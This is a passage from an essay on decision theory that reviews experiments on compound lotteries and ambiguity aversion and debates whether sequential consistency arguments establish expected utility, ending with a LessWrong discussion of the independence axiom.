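| Dan, $100 prize | $33.33 | depends on belief | $28.37 | $33.33 |
| Frank, $100 prize | $50.00 | depends on belief | $41.72 | $25.00 |
| Segal group, $2 prize (41 people) | $1.11 | $0.91 | $0.85 | $1.07 |
| Segal group, $20 prize (17 people) | $8.85 | $7.22 | $7.57 | $8.57 |
| Smooth or bundling group, $2 prize (42 people) | $1.04 | $0.78 | $0.96 | $0.79 |
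| Smooth or bundling group, $20 prize (16 people) | $7.66 | $5.34 | $6.36 | $6.47 |

Each of the two groups contains roughly 40% of the subjects. But Halevy sorted people by three of the four prices in the table, so the match between those columns and the theories is partly built in. Halevy also assigned every subject to a group, so even someone who set prices at random would have ended up in one. The prices of 36 subjects in the first round and 11 in the second fitted none of the theories, and Halevy assigned these subjects by the difference between their prices for the known and one-colour urns. In the $20 round, Halevy placed 8 of the 17 people in the Segal group this way.

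Halevy sorted the subjects without using their prices for the unknown urn, so he used those prices as a test. In Segal's model, subjects who price the unknown urn below the known urn should price the one-colour urn above the uniform urn. In the rival theories, they should price it below. Let V₁, V₂, V₃ and V₄ be the prices of the known, unknown, uniform and one-colour urns. The correlation between V₂−V₁ and V₄−V₃ should be negative in the Segal groups and positive in the others. It was −0.62 and −0.77 in the two Segal groups, and 0.45 and 0.59 in the other two.

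These numbers are weaker evidence for the theories than they seem. People were placed in the Segal group because their V₄ was close to their V₁, so any error in V₁ pushes the two differences in opposite directions. In the other group, selection has the reverse effect. Even if all four prices were independent and spread evenly over the scale, the correlation would be about 0.55 among people whose price for the uniform urn lay between their prices for the known and one-colour urns, which is close to what Halevy found in the smooth or bundling groups.

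The selling-price method can also give a figure that differs from the certainty equivalent for people who neither reduce compound lotteries nor maximize expected utility. Halevy replies that Segal's model still predicts equal stated prices for the known and one-colour urns.

Halevy and Ozdenoren (2021), in *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries*, list several replications of the basic association between reduction and ambiguity neutrality, including one in a representative US sample. They also identify an assumption called calibration that connects the two attitudes. An agent who satisfies it values a bet on an unknown urn the same as a two-stage lottery whose known odds match the agent's beliefs. Given calibration and a condition on beliefs, anyone who reduces compound lotteries must be ambiguity neutral.

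Segal's explanation therefore doesn't easily account for people who reduce two-stage lotteries and still avoid the unknown urn. People who don't reduce them but are neutral are less of a problem, because Dan would also be neutral if he believed that the urn held a single colour.

### People who can multiply the probabilities

Halevy found only one person who reduced compound lotteries but was not ambiguity neutral. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (2015), Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido looked for more such people among 75 engineering students at an elite French school and 40 students from other fields. Subjects chose between bets with a €50 prize and a list of sure amounts. To create the unknown urn, a participant drew two balls, unseen, from a bag of twelve. One of the three compound lotteries copied this procedure with known odds, which should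 have made it easy to see the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery.

Of the 17 subjects who reduced, 4 were ambiguity averse, and all 4 were engineers. Among the 30 neutral subjects, 17 did not reduce. The link between reduction and ambiguity neutrality was still far stronger than chance, but weaker in both directions than Halevy found. Four people are weak evidence against a theory, but because all of them came from the more mathematical group, the result suggested studying that group next.

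In a separate study of 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues found support for time neutrality, another part of Segal's model. On average, subjects valued a bet about the same whether its risk resolved in the first stage or in a single draw.

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 actuaries at an international congress, whose work is largely pricing risk, with 125 social science students at Bocconi University in Milan. Subjects bet on the colour of a card. The prize was €20 for students and €200 for actuaries, one in ten of whom was paid. In the main compound bet, the deck was equally likely to have 25% or 75% winning cards. They expressed each discount as a percentage of the value of the known 50% deck, or of the other bet if the subject valued it more. On this measure, Dan's discount for the compound bet would be 11.4%.

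The students' average discount was 13.6%. The actuaries' was 2.3%, which was not significantly different from zero after a correction for testing several hypotheses. For a deck of unknown composition, the two groups' average discounts were almost identical, at 19.1% for students and 19.0% for actuaries. The correlation between the two discounts was 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries.

Aydogan and colleagues conclude that failing to reduce is sufficient for a non-neutral attitude to ambiguity, but not necessary among sophisticated subjects. Of the 21 actuaries who did not reduce, 20 were non-neutral. But 15 of the 35 non-neutral actuaries did reduce, and Segal's model cannot explain their attitudes.

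In another of their bets, the deck was either all red or all black, and subjects did not know the odds. If Dan gave each colour an even chance, he would value this bet like a coin toss and ask for no discount, but the actuaries' average discount was 12.1%. A defender of Segal could add another layer, in which the agent is unsure what the odds are and doesn't reduce that uncertainty either. This would explain the students' choices, but it is a strained account of people who price two-stage lotteries with known odds almost correctly.

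Actuaries differ from students in age, training and experience, so the comparison cannot show that the ability to multiply probabilities explains their different results. In *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) addressed this by teaching the skill to a randomly chosen half of 130 students in Hamburg, none of whom studied mathematical subjects. That half learned to reduce compound lotteries from a booklet with worked examples, while the other half learned three rules of Dutch grammar.

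For each bet, the experimenters then found the known chance of winning that a subject considered just as good. They did this for both the event and its opposite, and measured aversion by how far the sum of the two chances fell below 100%. The bets included compound lotteries, an envelope of coloured stones in unknown proportions, and the price of a share on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| | Learned Dutch grammar | Learned to reduce |
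|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a symmetric compound lottery | 55% | 83% |
| Aversion to the symmetric compound lottery | 14.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Aversion to the asymmetric compound lottery | 13.9 points | 4.3 points |
| Aversion to the unknown envelope | 22.2 points | 17.8 points |
| Aversion to the share-price bet | 26.2 points | 21.4 points |
| Correlation between aversion to the symmetric lottery and to the envelope | 0.64 | −0.01 |

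The lesson removed most of the dislike of compound lotteries but left a large aversion to ambiguity. Wu and colleagues infer that Segal's explanation reverses cause and effect. People who can't work out the odds of a compound lottery experience those odds as unknown, and avoid the lottery because they dislike ambiguity. This would explain why the two aversions are strongly correlated in untrained groups and why the correlation disappears after the lesson.

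The evidence that ambiguity aversion survived the lesson is strong, but the lesson may have reduced it somewhat. For the unknown envelope, the standard errors imply a 95% interval from a rise of about 3.5 points to a fall of about 12, and a fall of 12 would match the drop for the symmetric compound lottery. Halevy's earlier teaching also seems to have had mixed results. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that 20–30% of the subjects in that 2012 study remained non-neutral after learning to reduce compound lotteries.

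A defender of Segal might object that the lesson applied only to lotteries with printed odds, and that the students may not have seen that the method also applied to the envelope, which had none. But accepting this objection means giving up calibration, because the students would then be treating the envelope differently from a compound lottery with the same odds.

The lesson also affects how to interpret the stage-by-stage model when the odds are known. Before the lesson, many people valued compound lotteries roughly as Dan does. Most of the aversion disappeared after one short booklet taught them to calculate the final odds, which suggests that it was not a settled taste.

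## Does rejecting reduction answer the argument that consistent choice requires expected utility?

The sequential argument makes it harder to reject mixture independence just because one finds it unconvincing as an axiom about lotteries. According to this argument, an agent who violates mixture independence, and whose choices alternate with chance events, will sometimes make a plan and then abandon it.

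Peter Hammond gave the best-known version of this argument in 1988. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, and Volij (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, worked on a version with three separate assumptions: consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction. Consequentialism means that a choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Dynamic consistency means that the agent's later choices carry out the plan it preferred at the start.

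Suppose an agent prefers ticket p to ticket q. A chance event leads to a choice between them with probability α, and to ticket r otherwise. Consequentialism implies that an agent who reaches the choice takes p, just as if nothing had come before. Dynamic consistency implies that the agent had planned to take p, so the two-stage lottery with p looked at least as good at the start as the one with q. This is compound independence, and reduction turns it into mixture independence. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) states the result as a theorem. If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy consequentialism and reduction, then dynamic consistency holds exactly when mixture independence does.

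### Four versions of one choice

The Kahneman–Tversky choices, now in dollars, show where each assumption enters.

- Outright: the agent chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000.
- Late: the agent has a 25% chance of winning a first draw, and makes the same choice only after winning it.
- Early: the draws are the same, but the agent must choose before the first one.
- Single draw: the agent chooses between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000.

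Consequentialism requires the same choice in the outright and late versions. Dynamic consistency requires the same choice in the late and early versions, and reduction requires the same choice in the early version and the single draw. Together, the three assumptions require the same choice in the outright version and the single draw. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose differently in those two, so they must violate at least one of the assumptions.

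Dan, with his f(p) = p/(2−p), shares their preferences. He values an 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,667, so he takes the sure $3,000. In the single draw, he prefers the 20% chance of $4,000, which he values at $444, to the 25% chance of $3,000, which he values at $429. With two draws, he values the lottery stage by stage. The $4,000 ticket is worth $2,667 to him once he reaches it, so a 25% chance of reaching it is worth $381, less than the $429 he assigns to a 25% chance of reaching $3,000. He therefore plans to take the $3,000, and he does so if he wins the first draw.

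Grace has the same f but multiplies the probabilities of the two draws together, so she plans to take the $4,000 ticket. What she does after winning the first draw depends on which other assumption she gives up.

| | Outright | Late | Early | Single draw | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | reduction |
| Grace, if resolute | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | consequentialism |
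| Grace, if not | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | dynamic consistency |

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consequentialism. He holds that a risk the agent has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and still matters to later choices. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice recommends similar behaviour, with the agent adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute Grace takes the $4,000 ticket after winning the first draw, although she would take the $3,000 if someone offered her the same choice without an earlier draw. Segal (1997), in *Dynamic consistency and reference points*, also explored this route and showed that preferences which differ from one point in a decision tree to another can satisfy reduction and dynamic consistency without becoming expected utility.

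If Grace is not resolute, she changes her mind after the first draw. If she doesn't foresee this, a trader can charge her twice. Suppose she holds a claim to $3,000 if she wins the first draw. She pays $10 to swap it for a claim to the $4,000 ticket and, if she wins, pays another $100 to swap back. She ends up with what her original claim would have given her, less $10 if she loses the draw or $110 if she wins. If Grace foresees her change of mind, she avoids this, but she would pay up to $15.87 to bind herself to the $4,000 ticket in advance.

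Dan doesn't need willpower or a way to bind himself to his plan. Dekel and colleagues compare Segal's approach with Machina's. Machina starts from initial preferences and derives later ones from them, while Segal starts from preferences over second-stage tickets and derives the earlier ones. Under both approaches, a person's actions always match their plans.

Nebout and Dubois (2014), in *When Allais meets Ulysses*, tested all three assumptions on the same subjects, using multistage lotteries built around the common ratio effect, the pattern in the Kahneman–Tversky choices. Changing the probabilities affected violations of reduction and dynamic consistency, and changing the prizes affected violations of consequentialism. More than a quarter of the subjects satisfied independence but violated two of the other three axioms. In the four versions above, this happens when someone switches at one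 link and switches back at another. Someone choosing at random in those four versions would do this 37.5% of the time, so the finding may partly reflect careless answers. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer how someone will behave in a tree from their choices between simple lotteries.

### What does consistency cost Dan?

Etchart-Vincent says that rejecting reduction gives "normative immunity" but makes calculations in decision trees awkward. Dan can't be accused of abandoning his plans, but he would pay up to $15.87 to swap the two-draw choice for a single draw with a 20% chance of $4,000.

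Rejecting reduction can cost Dan money, and this is easiest to see when the gamble itself gives him no choices to make. An urn holds 100 numbered balls, of which numbers 76 to 95 pay $4,000 and the rest pay nothing. Dan will first hear whether the number drawn is above 75, and later hear the number itself. He values this two-stage gamble at $381. If someone offers to announce the number all at once for $50, he accepts, because the single draw is worth $444 to him. Whichever ball comes up, he is $50 poorer than if he had refused, so the lottery he gave up stochastically dominates the one he bought.

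The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has defended agents who pay to bind themselves by arguing that the better course was never really open to them, since they knew they would not follow it through. Dan can't use this defence, because he only had to say no to take the better course.

The ball-by-ball comparison uses no probabilities, so it avoids another objection, that the charge compares final odds and therefore assumes what Dan denies. The comparison assumes only that Dan should care about how much money he ends up with, not how he learns the result. Grace also violates dominance, but over tickets, as Ben does when he multiplies through.

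Dan's loss would be more serious if a trader could repeat it, but that can't happen if Dan accepts a trade only when he prefers the new position, fees included. His ranking of two-stage lotteries is transitive, so after any series of such trades he prefers what he holds to what he started with, and he can't be holding his original lottery minus a fee. Compound independence extends this protection to trades made between the draws, because a ticket he prefers at that point also improves the whole lottery as he ranked it at the start. Once he has bought the single draw, Dan would want at least $63.49 to go back to two stages. He may still make such a payment on each new gamble, as with an insurance premium.

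This protection assumes that nobody changes Dan's position without his agreement. Suppose the trader takes the $50 and then threatens to announce first whether the number is above 75. The announcement would again lower the value of Dan's position by $63.49, so he would pay again to prevent it. An enforceable promise from the trader would protect him, and so would covering his ears, because either way the uncertainty would resolve for him all at once. An expected-utility maximizer who cared only about money would ignore the threat. Paying to avoid something unpleasant isn't irrational in itself, so the force of this example depends on whether Dan's dislike of partial news is reasonable.

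A trader who can change only how the gamble is described could do Dan more harm. The same draw can be described as one round with 20 winning balls out of 100, or as two rounds in which 25 of the 100 balls reach the second round and 20 of those win. If Dan's valuation depends on the wording, he will sell the gamble for $390 after hearing the two-round description and buy it back for $440 after hearing the one-round description, losing $50 each time. His ranking of described lotteries is still transitive, but the same gamble appears in it twice. To prevent this, Dan has to define stages by something the wording can't change, such as when he actually learns something.

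Some situations have no such moments. When two players move simultaneously, a player who randomizes faces two draws, their own and the opponent's, and neither has to come first. Suppose Dan wins $100 if he matches an opponent who shows heads half the time. If he treats his own draw as the first stage, every strategy is worth $33.33 to him. If he treats the opponent's draw as the first stage, always showing heads, always showing tails and mixing them evenly are still worth $33.33 each. But showing heads three-quarters of the time gives him a coin flip between a 75% and a 25% chance of winning, which is worth only $29.52 to him.

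Dekel and colleagues prove that if both players see themselves as moving first, compound independence guarantees a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. It also guarantees that players willingly carry out whatever their randomization selects. If players see themselves as moving second, an equilibrium may not exist. The two views give the same equilibria in every game only if the players maximize expected utility. Without reduction, then, a description of the players' moves and payoffs isn't enough to predict what they will do.

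### Can it be reasonable to care how uncertainty resolves?

Hammond treats reduction as part of caring only about outcomes. In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank (2013) describe how dynamic consistency, reduction and a separability condition (the counterpart of consequentialism here) can all follow from one broader hypothesis. The hypothesis is roughly that only consequences matter, so the shape of the decision tree should not affect which consequences the agent chooses. Someone who accepts it can't discard reduction and keep the other assumptions.

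The blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) proposes testing a general rule of choice on an agent assumed to care only about accumulating money. A rule that leads this agent into an avoidable loss serves that aim badly, so it is a poor candidate for a general rule. Dan's rule appears to fail this test when he pays $50 for the single announcement. However, the post presents the argument as a sketch, and its last step, from lotteries over money to decisions in general, relies on expected utility being the simplest rule that passes.

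Dan's defender can answer that Dan does not care only about money. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that the chance of getting a good can have value apart from whether the person gets it. If an agent can give a good to only one of two people, tossing a coin gives each a fair chance, and the agent has a reason to honour the result afterwards. The agent then stays consistent by violating consequentialism, because the past coin toss still matters to the choice.

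For Allais-type choices, Bradley and Stefánsson favour giving up reduction. After a favourable first draw, an agent who wants to eliminate risk or future regret can do so by taking the sure prize. The fact that the first draw is over doesn't change that, so the agent should plan from the beginning to take the sure prize. In the static choice, the agent cannot eliminate the risk and may reasonably choose differently.

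Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatment formalizes dynamic consistency incorrectly. In Ellsberg's urn of red, black and yellow balls, a bet on red has a known one-third chance of winning. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, that chance could be anything from one-third to one. An agent who knows that this news will arrive before the choice faces a different problem from one who must choose without it, and so has a reason to treat the two problems differently.

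These arguments support rejecting reduction in general better than they support Dan's particular rule. Bradley and Stefánsson hypothesize that chances have diminishing marginal value, so that half a chance of a good is worth more than half the good, but Dan values a half-chance of $100 at only $33.33. They also think that an agent who wants to avoid risk or regret should prefer to choose after the first draw, whereas Dan would pay to replace the two-draw choice with a single draw. Time neutrality also means he can't justify his rule by saying that he is anxious to know early or would rather wait. His reason has to be that he dislikes getting the news in pieces, like Dillenberger's student who would rather not hear a grade for each exam question. That dislike is less plausible when both draws take place within a second than it is for exam results.

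Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether an agent's ends can include attitudes to uncertain prospects or only outcomes. In the paper's example, Frieda has Allais preferences and pays a small fee to bind herself to a lottery that she could have reached for free.

If attitudes to prospects are ends, Frieda may be getting what she wants, and her fee doesn't show that she is irrational. But then any general rule about risk is hard to defend. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could reasonably choose a safe option that turns out worse in every possible case. Thoma makes the same objection to valuing chances for their own sake, since nothing then guarantees that a higher chance of a good thing is better. The objection also applies to this defence of Dan, because Segal's model assumes that he always prefers a larger sure prize, even inside a lottery.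 A defender who treats ways of resolving uncertainty as ends has to explain why no such end could ever override that preference.

If only outcomes count, Frieda's sure loss is a real fault. Thoma argues that she can avoid it without adopting expected utility, by acting against her preference at one point. This is possible because caring only about outcomes usually leaves open how much risk to take. If Cookie Monster wants only cookies, that desire does not settle whether he should give up 40 cookies for a 50% chance of 100. By the same reasoning, Dan could keep his attitude to risk and refuse to pay the $50. He would then depart from Segal's rule in some cases without having to maximize expected utility.

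Rejecting reduction therefore answers the charge that Dan cannot stick to his plans. It doesn't show that his payments are sensible, and the sequential argument can be revised to rely on those payments instead. The revised argument also needs the premise that only outcomes matter, and if Thoma is right, even that premise doesn't fully establish expected utility.

### The same argument on LessWrong

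In 2026, a post called *On The Independence Axiom* revived the dispute on LessWrong, a discussion site where expected utility has long been influential. According to the post, Hammond's result is that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. The post defines consequentialism narrowly, as choosing based only on what is still possible. Under that definition, the two premises imply only compound independence, and reduction is also needed to get mixture independence. The post gives up consequentialism and recommends resolute choice, as McClennen does.

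Elliott Thornley objected that a resolute agent either acts against their preferences when the time comes, or changes those preferences and so no longer defends the original ones. The post's author replied that the agent's real preference is about the whole course of events and never changes. Dan doesn't need this reply, because after the first draw he still wants what he planned to take.

Another of Thornley's objections is relevant to Dan. On the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if they knowingly end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The author accepted that this can happen to agents who plan around their future changes of mind. Dan already had the final odds he pays for, but not in a single draw, so whether he is money-pumped depends on whether getting those odds in a single draw counts as getting something different.

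The post's main positive example is an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Several readers doubted that this investor violates independence, since an expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility makes the same choices when gains compound. The author answered that the two choose differently when gains add instead of compounding. Another reader pointed out that sticking to a plan does not show a break with consequentialism, because expected-utility maximizers stick to their plans too.

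The post concludes that expected utility is also a bad description of AI systems and potential superintelligences. One reader asked whether agents that satisfy independence would come to control more resources in a market full of AI agents. Another replied that agents who maximize expected resources will do well if success is measured by expected resources, but that a different measure would favour different agents.
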